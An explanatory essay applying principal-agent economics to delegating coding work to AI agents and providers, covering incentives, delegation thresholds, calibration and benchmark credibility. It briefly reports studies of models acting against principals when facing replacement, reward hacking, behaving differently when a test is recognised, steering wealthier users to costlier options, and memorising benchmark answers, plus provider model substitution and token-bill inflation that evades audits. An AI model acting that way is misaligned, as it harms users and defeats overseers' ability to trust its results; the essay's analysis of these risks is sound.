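# Hidden competence without hidden effort in delegating to AI agents

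## Hidden effort and hidden ability in the economics of delegation

In delegation, someone who will bear the result of a task hands the work to someone else. Economists call the first party the principal and the second the agent. In what became the standard definition, Ross (1973) described an agent as acting "for, on behalf of, or as representative for" the principal in some set of decisions. Patients delegate to physicians, and shareholders to managers, and the principal usually knows less than the agent. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides the resulting problems into hidden action, of which effort is the typical case, and hidden information. The more common names, moral hazard and adverse selection, come from insurance, and Arrow thought they applied only to special cases.

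His caution matters for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model and its scaffold (the tools, instructions, memory and control loop around the model) that carries out multi-step tasks. It may have no reason to slack but still be unable to do the job, and possibly nobody, including its maker, knows in advance whether it can.

A firm with a long queue of bug reports can leave each bug to its own engineers or give it to a coding agent, rented from a provider that has its own interest in the sale. The agent reads the code and returns a patch. A correct patch saves the firm money, but one that only looks correct goes out to customers and costs much more than the original bug. Economists developed their theories about when to delegate by studying human workers, so this section begins with a human contractor in place of the coding agent.

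### Hidden effort

Moral hazard, or hidden effort, requires both a conflict of interest and a lack of information. CORE Econ's *Asymmetric information* gives the textbook account, in which an action benefits the principal but burdens the agent, and a contract cannot specify it because the principal cannot observe it or could not prove it in court.

Suppose that careful work on a bug raises the chance of a correct patch from 0.5 to 0.9, and that it takes extra effort the contractor values at $20. The firm sees only whether the patch holds. Under a flat fee, the contractor earns the same amount either way, so he is better off skipping the extra effort. A clause demanding care does not help much, since careful work still fails one time in ten and careless work succeeds half the time, so a single result can't prove whether the contractor was careful. The firm can instead pay a bonus b for a correct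 patch. Care is then worthwhile to the contractor if 0.9b − 20 is at least 0.5b, so the bonus must be at least $50.

The bonus also exposes the contractor to risk. One time in ten he loses $50 through bad luck despite being careful, and if he dislikes risk the firm has to compensate him for it. Holmstrom (1979) worked out the general case in *Moral hazard and observability*. Output depends on effort and chance, and the agent's utility is the utility of his pay minus a disutility that rises with effort. The principal sets a pay schedule, knowing that the agent will then choose the effort that suits him best. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines the expected time until a machine breaks down again. If the owner could watch him, the best contract would be a flat wage with effort at 1. Because the owner sees only how long the machine runs, pay has to rise with running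 time, effort falls to one half, and a weighted sum of the two sides' welfare drops from 3/4 to 9/16.

Monitoring recovers part of that loss. Holmstrom proved that an additional signal, ignoring the cost of collecting it, can make both sides better off if and only if it adds information about effort beyond what the output provides, however noisy the signal is. For the repairman, the signal might be which component failed, since he controls only some of them. For the contractor, it might be a log of whether he ran the tests.

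Pay by result works less well when a job has several parts. A contractor who gets a bonus for each closed report will pick the easy reports and skip the documentation. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described how he moved from models of pay for performance to broader models, in which employees handle several tasks and firms rely heavily on nonfinancial instruments.

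The problem disappears under some conditions. An agent who is indifferent to risk can take on the whole risk of the outcome, which aligns his interest with the principal's. A footnote in Holmstrom's 1979 paper covers another exception. If effort is no burden to the agent up to a limit he cannot exceed, he will work at that limit without any special incentive. This was a mathematical curiosity in 1979, but *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that something like it might hold for AI agents, because their designers could perhaps rule out shirking from the start. The paper adds that opaque and imperfectly aligned systems may be harder to control than people are.

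### Hidden ability

Now suppose the contractor always does his best, but the firm is unsure whether his best is good enough. The firm does not know his success probability on this bug, which is the chance that he fixes it correctly. This probability depends on the task, since the same contractor may be excellent on web pages and hopeless on a database. Hidden competence means that the principal does not know the agent's success probability on the task, whether or not anyone else does. The most famous result in the area concerns the narrower case in which the seller knows it.

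*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of second-hand cars. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. Since average quality is 1, they might start by offering 1.50. At that price, owners of cars better than 1.50 keep them, so the cars still on offer have an average quality of 0.75 and are worth about 1.13 to a buyer. If the price falls to 1.13, the next-best cars are withdrawn too, average quality falls to 0.56, and the remaining cars are worth 0.84 to a buyer. In general, the cars on offer at a price p have an average quality of p/2, so buyers will pay only three quarters of p. Trade therefore cannot be sustained at any price above zero, and no cars are sold.

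Total collapse depends on those numbers. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, gives a version with two qualities in which the good sellers sometimes stay. It fits providers of coding agents reasonably well. Suppose a good agent is worth $100 a day to the firm and costs its provider $80 to supply, while a poor one is worth $40 and costs $20. If half the agents on offer are poor, a firm that cannot tell them apart will pay at most $70, and the good providers withdraw. If a quarter are poor, the firm will pay up to $85 and all the providers stay, but the good ones withdraw once the poor share passes one third.

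Akerlof also solved the model for the case where owners know no more about their cars than buyers do. Owners then offer all the cars at any price above 1, buyers will pay up to 1.50, and trade takes place. So ignorance of quality does not by itself drive out the good cars. That happens only when someone knows the quality and gains by keeping quiet, which is what "adverse selection" strictly means.

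Some writing about AI uses "adverse selection" more loosely. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the term wherever the principal has incomplete or misleading information about an agent's capabilities before delegating. That definition covers every untested coding agent, even one whose provider knows as little about its capabilities as the principal does, and in that case Akerlof's conclusion does not follow. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, more carefully distinguishes cases by who knows the worker's ability and when. If the worker knows it from the start and the employer does not, the problem is adverse selection. If neither knows at first and the worker finds out on the job, Rasmusen calls the problem moral hazard with hidden knowledge.

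### Why the remedies differ

A $50 bonus gets careful work out of a contractor who is able to be careful. If a contractor's chance of earning it on each bug is 0.5 however hard he tries, the firm pays an average of $25 more per bug for the same patches as before. A firm can just as easily make the reverse mistake of assuming that a capable contractor will make the effort. Thorough testing can show that he is able to raise his chance to 0.9, but not whether he will try hard enough to do so.

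A failed patch also means different things in the two models. In Holmstrom's model, the principal can work out from the contract how much effort a rational agent will choose, so it learns nothing new about the agent from a bad result. The penalty for failure works because the agent anticipates it when choosing how much effort to make. When the agent's ability is unknown, the penalty may have no effect, but the failure is useful evidence of how the agent will do on the next bug.

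Remedies for hidden ability have to reveal information. In signalling, the informed side takes a costly step that reveals its quality. The classic case is Spence's model of education, where the signal works only because schooling costs able workers less. A provider's statement that its agent fixes 90 percent of bugs is merely a message, in Rasmusen's terms. It costs nothing to send, so a provider with a bad agent can send it too. In screening, the uninformed side sets a test or offers a choice of contracts. The Academy's example is an insurer that offers full cover at a high premium and cheaper cover with a deductible; customers who know they are low risks take the deductible. Akerlof listed some institutions that arise in response to the same problem, including guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let a disappointed buyer retaliate by not buying again.

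Signals and contract menus reveal what the other party already knows. If the provider does not know whether its agent can repair a particular firm's database code, these tools reveal little, and the firm has to learn from results and from tests, which work whether or not anyone knew the answer beforehand.

### The delegation threshold

Suppose a correct patch is worth $100 to the firm, an undetected failure costs it $400, and leaving the bug alone is worth nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating the fix is worth an average of 100p − 400(1 − p), or 500p − 400, which is positive only if p exceeds 0.8. In general, with a gain B and a loss L, the delegation threshold is L/(B + L). Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived thresholds of this kind for physicians deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

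Usually the firm has a better alternative than doing nothing. Suppose an engineer would fix the bug with probability 0.95 at a cost of $60, while a run of the agent costs $5. Using the engineer is then worth 500 × 0.95 − 400 − 60, which is $15, and the agent has to succeed with probability 0.84 to match her. The agent's success probability can be lower than hers by 0.11, which is the $55 saved divided by the $500 difference between a success and a failure. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) has a formula of the same form for choosing between an agent and a chat assistant, which divides the cost difference by the expected cost of a failure. As failures become more expensive, the cost difference matters less and the more reliable option becomes the better choice.

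Checking changes the value of delegating a good deal. Suppose a review catches 90 percent of bad patches, never rejects a good one, and a caught failure costs nothing beyond the review. Delegating with a review that costs k is then worth 100p − 40(1 − p) − k. The review is worthwhile as long as k is less than 360(1 − p), the expected loss it prevents.

| Cost of a review | Delegate and review from | Delegate without review from |
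|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| $40 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| above $72 | never | 0.80 |

With a $5 review, the firm can profitably use an agent that fails two times in three. Pauker and Kassirer found the same structure in medicine, where a doctor should test once the probability of disease passes one threshold and treat without testing once it passes a higher one. Tasks vary enormously in how much they cost to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) singles out formally verified code and mathematical proofs as work that a principal can delegate without trusting the agent. For an ordinary bug fix, a good test suite reduces the trust needed to the extent that it covers the behaviour that matters.

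Hidden effort can return, however, through the person who reviews the agent's work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand tasks to an AI and how hard to check the output. For a given level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a small difference in skill at spotting errors can switch a worker from one to the other. In their example, the AI succeeds with probability 0.65 and the worker with 0.75, and a failure means a loss of 6 for the worker but 12 for the institution, so the worker may rationally check less than the institution would like. In the bug queue, an engineer who personally loses only $50 from a bad patch gains $9 on average by reviewing an agent that is right 80 percent of the time. If the review takes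 effort she values at $40, she will skip it, even though it is worth $72 to the firm.

### Beliefs, calibration and discrimination

The firm does not know p, so it has to compare the threshold with its belief about p. Suppose it thinks a coding agent is equally likely to be strong, fixing 0.9 of bugs like these, or weak, fixing 0.5. Its prior belief, the one it holds before seeing any evidence, puts the chance of success at 0.7, and it keeps the bug rather than delegating it. The firm then tries the agent on an old bug whose answer it knows, and the agent succeeds. Strong agents succeed more often, so by Bayes' rule the probability that this one is strong rises from 0.5 to 0.64 (0.45 divided by 0.70). The firm's posterior belief, the one it holds after seeing the evidence, puts the chance of success on the next bug at 0.76. If the agent had failed, that chance would have been 0.57.

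Either way, the estimate stays below 0.8, so the firm does what it would have done without the trial. In medicine, according to a text on diagnostic tests from the National Academies Press, a test is useful only if its result can move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. Its example is an exercise test that leaves the probability at 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal, a difference many physicians would consider too small to make the test worthwhile. A second trial could change the firm's decision, because two successes in a row raise the estimate to 0.81, just enough to delegate.

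So far each agent has had one probability for all the bugs. In practice some bugs are harder than others, and the firm would like a forecast for each one, perhaps from the agent itself or from an engineer who has read the report. Forecasts can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so 80 percent of the bugs rated 80 percent end up fixed. Discrimination means that successes got higher ratings than failures. It is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If three fixed bugs had ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two failed ones had 0.7 and 0.3, the success has the higher rating in five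 of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Neither calibration nor discrimination is enough alone. Imagine 100 bugs, of which the agent will fix 70. A forecaster who rates every bug at 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5 and can't help the firm choose between bugs. Every rating is below the firm's threshold of 0.8, so it delegates nothing. A better forecaster accurately rates half the bugs at 0.9 and half at 0.5. The firm delegates the first 50 and gains an average of $50 on each, or $2,500 in total. There is some evidence that this kind of selective delegation works outside hypothetical examples. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which letting the AI decide alone whenever it was sufficiently confident came close to the best arrangement available.

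The confidence ratings have to match actual success rates, though. Suppose the second forecaster keeps the same ranking but reports 0.95 for the easy half and 0.85 for the hard half. The AUROC is still 0.74, but every rating now clears the threshold, so the firm hands over all 100 bugs without review and loses $5,000.

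## How much of each problem remains when the agent is an AI system

The contractor found care worthwhile if his bonus b satisfied 0.4b ≥ 20. More generally, the condition is w × 0.4b ≥ e, where w is the value of a dollar of bonus to whoever decides how much care to take, and e is the private cost of that care. For the contractor, w = 1 and e = 20. For a coding agent, both appear to be zero, because it has nothing to spend a bonus on and no free evening to gain from taking less care. The condition then becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true for any bonus, including none.

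With w and e at zero, the agent is indifferent between being careful and being careless, so its training and scaffold determine how many files it reads and whether it runs the tests. It can still be careless out of fixed habit, and the usual remedy of changing its pay no longer works. Uncertainty about ability never depended on pay. The firm that thought the agent equally likely to be strong or weak put the chance of success at 0.7 without considering what the agent stood to gain.

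According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an AI agent "faces no real consequences" for breaking an organisation's standards, and may read a task in a way no employee would. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model delegation to an artificial agent as a game in which the principal chooses where to place an approval step, given the ratio of possible harm to the cost of review. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the American Restatement of Agency on why a principal's control is always incomplete: no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Even an AI agent that executes commands almost mindlessly may do so far from perfectly.

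### Where an AI agent might get a stake

The argument fails if w and e are not zero. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, an essay written with Tom Davidson, concedes that economists' models assume agents work for pay and that AIs will probably receive no wage. It says this probably matters little, because a modeller could replace the wage with another resource the AI cares about, such as computing power. But whether a given coding agent cares about computing power for its own purposes is an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

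*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on a related question, how models behave when given a stake. It uses a text game in which each player's case contains a hidden unsafe option that only another player can uncover. A player can collect a local reward, or give it up and pay a query cost k to find the danger in the other player's case and post a warning. In one version, a script played the partner so that a query guaranteed success for the team, and Malenfant varied k and the model's share of the team's reward. A player interested only in its own payoff should query when its share exceeds 0.35 + k.

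Over 3,015 decisions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed that rule almost exactly. It never queried when its share was just below the boundary and always queried when its share was just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the predicted point. Claude Fable 5, however, queried in 98 percent of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it showed perfect understanding of the payoffs. Its stated reasons sometimes put the other player's safety first.

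So an AI agent can have a private cost of effort if its task description contains one. A firm whose scaffold tells the agent to use fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models process and providers bill for) has added such a cost. The experiment is weaker evidence about how models treat effort when the prompt doesn't mention a cost, since the game spelled out the payoffs. The responses also don't look like stable traits. When Fable 5 played the full game without a scripted partner, its query rate fell from 56 percent to 6 percent as the cost rose from zero to 0.15.

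Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, take a much stronger position. They consider a supervisor agent that splits a job among sub-agents and combines their answers. Each sub-agent's context window (the limited stretch of text a model can work from) contains material that the supervisor's does not. Nobody can easily infer a sub-agent's policy from its weights, and it may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all. They accept that none of this does harm while the sub-agents report truthfully and share the supervisor's goal, so their case rests on evidence that models sometimes acquire goals of their own. They cite simulations in which models from several developers acted against their principals after learning that they faced replacement. If such goals exist, they argue, all the economic tools for principal-agent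 problems apply, including monitoring and feedback on outcomes to address hidden action, and stronger screening to address hidden types.

The simulations show that a conflict can arise when the scenario threatens a model's continued operation. An ordinary bug report contains no such threat, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that most present-day agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", although it expects this to change once agents act for many different people and organisations. Training can also produce behaviour that resembles shirking, because a system rewarded on an imperfect measure may learn to exploit its loopholes instead of doing the work. A model may also perform differently when it recognises a test, so good evaluation results may not carry over to real tasks. Even if a model has its own goal, incentive pay works only if the principal knows what the model values and can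 supply or withhold it.

Divergence from the principal's wishes does not always involve a goal, either. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes to invented users. In one trial, the user wanted the most affordable flight to Chicago. The agent offered a $91 economy ticket when it had no personal data, but recommended a $601 business-class seat after finding three emails about finance in the user's inbox. Eight of the models systematically steered wealthier users to more expensive options when the requests were identical. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap on flights averaged $198. Some models still steered users this way when explicitly asked for the cheapest option.

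Priyanshu and colleagues do not assume that the agent has intentions or a utility function, and nothing in the set-up lets it gain from a more expensive ticket. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes the general point that divergence "does not require psychological self-interest". For the person buying the ticket, the steering works like a lack of ability, because it is there before the task starts, no bonus will change it, and it lowers the chance that the agent finds the cheapest flight. A trial run with known fares could expose it.

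*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that competing incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal–agent problem. They are not sufficient because a fully informed principal could write a contract that dealt with them. They are not necessary if "principal–agent problem" includes cases of hidden ability, though hidden effort requires them.

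### The provider's stake

A coding agent may gain nothing by doing less, but the provider that pays for its computation saves money. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use "shadow principals" to mean the developers, platforms and advertisers whose objectives an agent may serve alongside its user's. The provider is the shadow principal that matters most for hidden effort. Suppose it charges the firm $5 per bug and can choose between a large model that costs $3 to run and succeeds with probability 0.9, and a small one that costs $0.50 and succeeds with probability 0.6. Choosing the small model saves the provider $2.50 per bug. If a correct patch is worth $500 more to the firm than an undetected failure, that choice costs the firm $150 on average. Here w is 1 and e is 2.50, and a bonus above $8.33 per correct patch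 would make the large model more profitable for the provider.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, work out this problem in general. The party they call the agent is a specialist business that picks a model, decides how many tokens to spend and pays for them, so it corresponds to the provider here. The principal sees only the quality of the output. Model m with x tokens produces accuracy

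q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k governs how quickly it gets there. The provider receives a share α of the output's value and pays c per token, so it maximises αq − cx. The solution is to spend (1/k) ln(α/τ) tokens, where τ = c/(Mk) is the share below which even the first token does not pay for itself.

A smaller share therefore leads the provider to use fewer tokens, which is ordinary slacking. The provider also chooses the model. Typically, the cheap model is more profitable at low shares, and the provider switches abruptly to the better one at some threshold. The principal's best share for a given model is √τ, but if that is below the threshold, the principal has to offer the threshold share to get the better model.

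Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to small open-weight models, which anyone can download, on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. In one pairing, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters cost four times as much per token as one with 1 billion. The theory predicted that the provider would switch to the larger model when paid 37 percent of the value, and a learning algorithm acting as the provider switched at 41 percent. On the fitted curves, accuracy on the mathematics problems jumps at the predicted point from about 47 percent to about 70 percent. The principal earns more by paying 37 percent of the value for the larger model than by paying 14 percent, the best share with the smaller one.

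In another pairing, the provider would not use the more capable model even if it received the whole value. This is not a failure of incentives. The formal model implies that a provider will adopt the more capable model under some share only if a single owner who bore all the costs and kept all the output would also choose it.

These results show how a profit-seeking provider would respond to a contract, but they do not measure what real providers do. The players were algorithms trained to maximise their payoffs, and Sreenivas and Larson set most of the price ratios so that a switch would occur.

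**Silent substitution.** A provider can also advertise one model and run another. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain that providers have a motive to do this because a smaller or compressed version of a model needs less memory and computation, and the customer sees only text. A provider might also reroute requests because its servers are busy. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the output of original models from that of compressed copies, but accuracy stayed around 50 percent, no better than guessing. They also point out that a provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

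Detection has since improved in some settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for legitimate differences in how providers run models, and counts the responses that still look odd. With 200 requests and one response in ten coming from a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test setting. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 7 percent of the time. In one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution. The auditor needs to run the advertised model on its own machines, so the method can't be used for models whose weights are secret.

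The substitutions in that study were artificial mixtures, so they don't show how common the practice is. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives some idea of exposure to it. The paper identified 17 "shadow APIs", third-party services that offer access to models but come with little information about who runs the services, and found their addresses in 187 research papers.

If the provider substitutes a different model after a firm has carefully tested its agent, the firm has measured the success probability of a system it no longer uses. The provider's decision about effort then affects the firm as a change in the agent's competence.

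**Billing by the token.** A flat fee rewards the provider for using too little computation, while a price per token can reward it for using too much or claiming to have used more than it did. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), most major providers charge for a model's reasoning but show the user only a summary of it. In its example, a single request used 2,624 reasoning tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes a provider that overstates the count from one that pads the reasoning with irrelevant text. Padding is harder to catch because the tokens exist. With agents, a provider could also inflate the number of model calls.

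*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on three proposed auditing schemes. Under the most permissive one, a provider could inflate its count of hidden reasoning tokens by an average of 1,469 percent without detection, turning an accurate bill of $100 into one of about $1,569. Even when the user could read all the reasoning, the provider could overstate the count by about 51 percent, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proposes charging by the character, which removes the gain from misreporting how the text is split, though a provider would still earn more from a longer text.

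Like the research on substitution, this research shows what a dishonest provider could get away with, but not how many try. An inflated bill makes delegating more expensive for the firm without making the patch worse, whereas a cheaper model makes the patch more likely to fail.

### Who knows what

Including the provider brings back the problem of hidden effort, though the effort is now the provider's rather than the agent's. Adding this third party also changes the problem of hidden competence. Akerlof's car owner knew exactly what he was selling, but it is much less clear who, if anyone, knows how competent a coding agent is.

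| | User | AI agent | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model ran, with how much computation | Can rarely check | Unreliable even about its own size | Knows |
| Results on other customers' tasks | Sees what the provider publishes | Sees none, unless someone supplies them | Can know, if it collects them |
| What this task requires | Knows most, much of it unwritten | Knows what the user has shown it | Knows little |
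| What happened during the run | Sees the output and perhaps a log | Has what remains in its context | Can keep the full record |
| Chance of success on this task | Does not know | Can offer an estimate of uncertain worth | May know an average for similar tasks |

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) treats adverse selection as agents knowing more than principals about their own abilities, as human job applicants generally do. But when Cai and colleagues asked models about their own size or compression, fewer than 5 percent of the answers were right. A system that cannot report its size may still have useful information about whether it can fix a bug, but we should not assume that it knows its probability of success and is concealing it.

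Economics has a model for the case in which nobody knows. In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, first published in 1982, Bengt Holmström supposed that a young manager's talent is as much a mystery to the manager as to employers. Output in each period is

y = η + a + ε,

or talent plus effort plus luck. Employers see only y, and they set the next wage according to what they now believe about η. Because they cannot separate effort from talent, the manager works hard early on in order to look talented. Employers expect this and subtract the effort they anticipate, so the hard work fools nobody. The manager still cannot ease off, since employers would put the lower output down to a lack of talent. As the record grows, each new result moves their belief less, and the incentive fades.

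For an AI agent with no stake, a is a constant, and the part of the model about impressing employers no longer applies, but learning about η still does. Suppose the initial belief about η has mean m and precision h (one over its variance), and luck has precision g. After n results that average ȳ once the constant is subtracted, the belief has mean (hm + ngȳ)/(h + ng). The user, agent and provider could all calculate this, and would get the same answer if they had seen the same results.

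The provider, however, does have something like a career. By Holmström's reasoning, it has the most reason to run the expensive model while new customers are still forming their opinions, and less afterward.

Shared and one-sided ignorance have different effects even when the firm's own belief is the same. Take the firm that puts an agent's success probability at 0.7 and has a $5 review that catches nine bad patches in ten. Before paying the provider, it expects to gain $53 per bug. The gain would be $81 if the agent were strong and $25 if it were weak. If the provider knows no more than the firm, the firm will accept a price of up to $53, and neither side is exploiting the other. Now suppose the provider has seen the agent fail on half of all similar bugs at other companies. If it doesn't tell the firm, it can charge up to $28 per bug more than the service is worth. A provider that knows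 its agent is strong still can't charge more than $53 for a service worth $81, and may leave the market if its costs are above $53. This is adverse selection in Akerlof's sense, between the user and the provider.

Adverse selection, where the provider knows more than the firm about an agent's ability, is easy to confuse with uncertainty that both share. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) formally models AI agents in a labour market, with one unobserved variable for ability and another for action. It predicts that adverse selection will affect newly introduced agents most, with slow uptake, low prices and few chances to learn from real work. The same effects could occur if nobody, including the provider, yet knew how good the new agent was. The provider's attitude to a trial is a clue to which situation the firm is in. A provider that shares the firm's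 uncertainty loses nothing on average, except the cost of the trial, by letting the firm test the agent first, while a provider that knows its agent is weak would prefer that the firm didn't test it.

In practice, a provider may know that its agent fixes 80 percent of bugs across all customers but not how well it will work on one firm's twenty-year-old database code. The firm may know more about that code than the provider does. Sreenivas and Larson note that if the value of a task is the principal's private information, the other party has to screen the principal. The same applies when the private information is about the task's difficulty. If a provider charges one price for every fixed bug and nothing for failures, the firms with the worst code have the most to gain from signing up.

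## Benchmark scores as credentials

A provider that knows its coding agent is good can't convince buyers with a bare claim, so providers publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common method of grading. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes these scores as a form of certification, but adds that their correlation with real-world performance "can often be tenuous". The standard theory of when a credential is informative comes from the similar problem employers face in interpreting degrees.

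### How a credential can work without teaching anything

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. A less able person is worth 1 to the employer and an able person is worth 2. Anyone can acquire education, but y units cost a less able person y and an able person only y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer believes that people with at least y* units are able, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1.

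Applicants then acquire either y* or nothing, since any other amount costs more without raising their pay. A less able applicant nets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so he goes without if y* is above 1. An able applicant nets 2 − y*/2 with education, so she acquires it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly. The employer finds that every educated worker is worth 2, as expected, and has no reason to change the rule.

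In this model, education teaches nothing useful. If half the applicants are able and education doesn't exist, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With a requirement of 1.5 units of education, the able are left with 1.25 after paying for it and the less able get 1, so both groups are worse off. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 wastes more effort without making the sorting more accurate.

Education separates the two groups only because it costs them different amounts. If it cost both groups y, able applicants would have no more reason to acquire it than less able ones, and employers could not use the credential to tell them apart. Spence showed that the requirement may still persist. If employers pay 1.5 to people who meet it and 1 to people who don't, everybody will meet it as long as it costs less than 0.5. The credential is then necessary for the higher wage but contains no information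 about who is able.

### What a score costs the provider

Although the agent takes the test, the provider sends the signal. The provider chooses which version of the agent to enter and with what settings, often decides whether to publish the result, and collects the higher price if the score impresses buyers. The relevant signaling costs are therefore the provider's.

Running a benchmark is cheap by the standards of the industry. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, runs of OpenAI's flagship model on one demanding benchmark cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. That price would not deter a provider with a weak model, but the model would get a low score in an honest test, and the provider would have to build a better model to get a higher one.

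Suppose a high score is worth $5 million in extra revenue. The provider of a strong agent can get one for the $50,000 that a run costs, while the provider of a weak agent would first have to spend $20 million on training. Only the strong agent's provider would profit from getting the score, so buyers can use it to tell the two agents apart. This can work even if the tasks have no commercial value. No firm rents a coding agent to play puzzle games, but a high score on them could still be a good credential if providers of weak agents could not get one cheaply.

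A provider that spends the $20 million ends up with a better agent, so the buyer has no complaint. Cheaper methods are a problem if they raise the score without raising the chance of a correct patch. A weak agent's provider will use the cheapest method available, so scores can separate weak agents from strong ones only if that method costs more than $5 million. If it costs $200,000, both providers will publish high scores.

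A high score can lose its value as a credential well before every weak agent has one. The firm needs a success probability of 0.8 to delegate a bug without review, and it thinks half the agents on offer are strong (with a success probability of 0.9) and half are weak (0.5). If all the strong agents and a share λ of the weak ones have high scores, a high-scoring agent is strong with probability 1/(1 + λ), and the firm should estimate the agent's chance of success at 0.5 + 0.4/(1 + λ). This estimate is 0.9 if no weak agent can get a high score and 0.7 if they all can, and it falls below 0.8 once λ passes one third.

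### Test questions in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is about as close as a public benchmark comes to the firm's queue of bugs. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its patch passes tests it has not seen. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier one.

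The projects and their repairs are public, and models learn from public code. Part of a provider's score may therefore come from repairs its model saw in training, even if the provider didn't intend this. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach, to see whether they already knew the answers. Another model graded how much each one revealed, and a further check tested whether GPT-5 had given the answer away. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, told only a problem's identifier, produced details of the description and the repair, down to the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 also reproduced a repair.

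These examples show that the models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI didn't publish the number of problems affected or estimate how many points each model gained, so a buyer can't tell from the audit which provider benefited most.

The audit also found faults in the grading. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the problem description, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. The faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent, not far above the record at the time, 80.9 percent.

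Faulty tests make memorised answers more useful. If a test requires a name that the problem doesn't state, an agent that has seen the original repair may have memorised it, while an equally good programmer that hasn't seen the repair must guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced it. When the best agents all solve the ordinary problems, such recall can decide which one ranks first.

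OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. Over eight months, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI examined them in two ways. Researchers working with AI investigators judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

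The best agent's score of 80.3 percent means it passed 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the tasks it passed were broken. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105 of them. It could have done so without memorising anything. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass, which the engineers considered the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Other tests required details that an agent might guess.

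OpenAI sells coding agents, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use, although its findings about memorised answers counted against its own model as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were faulty.

### Practising for the test

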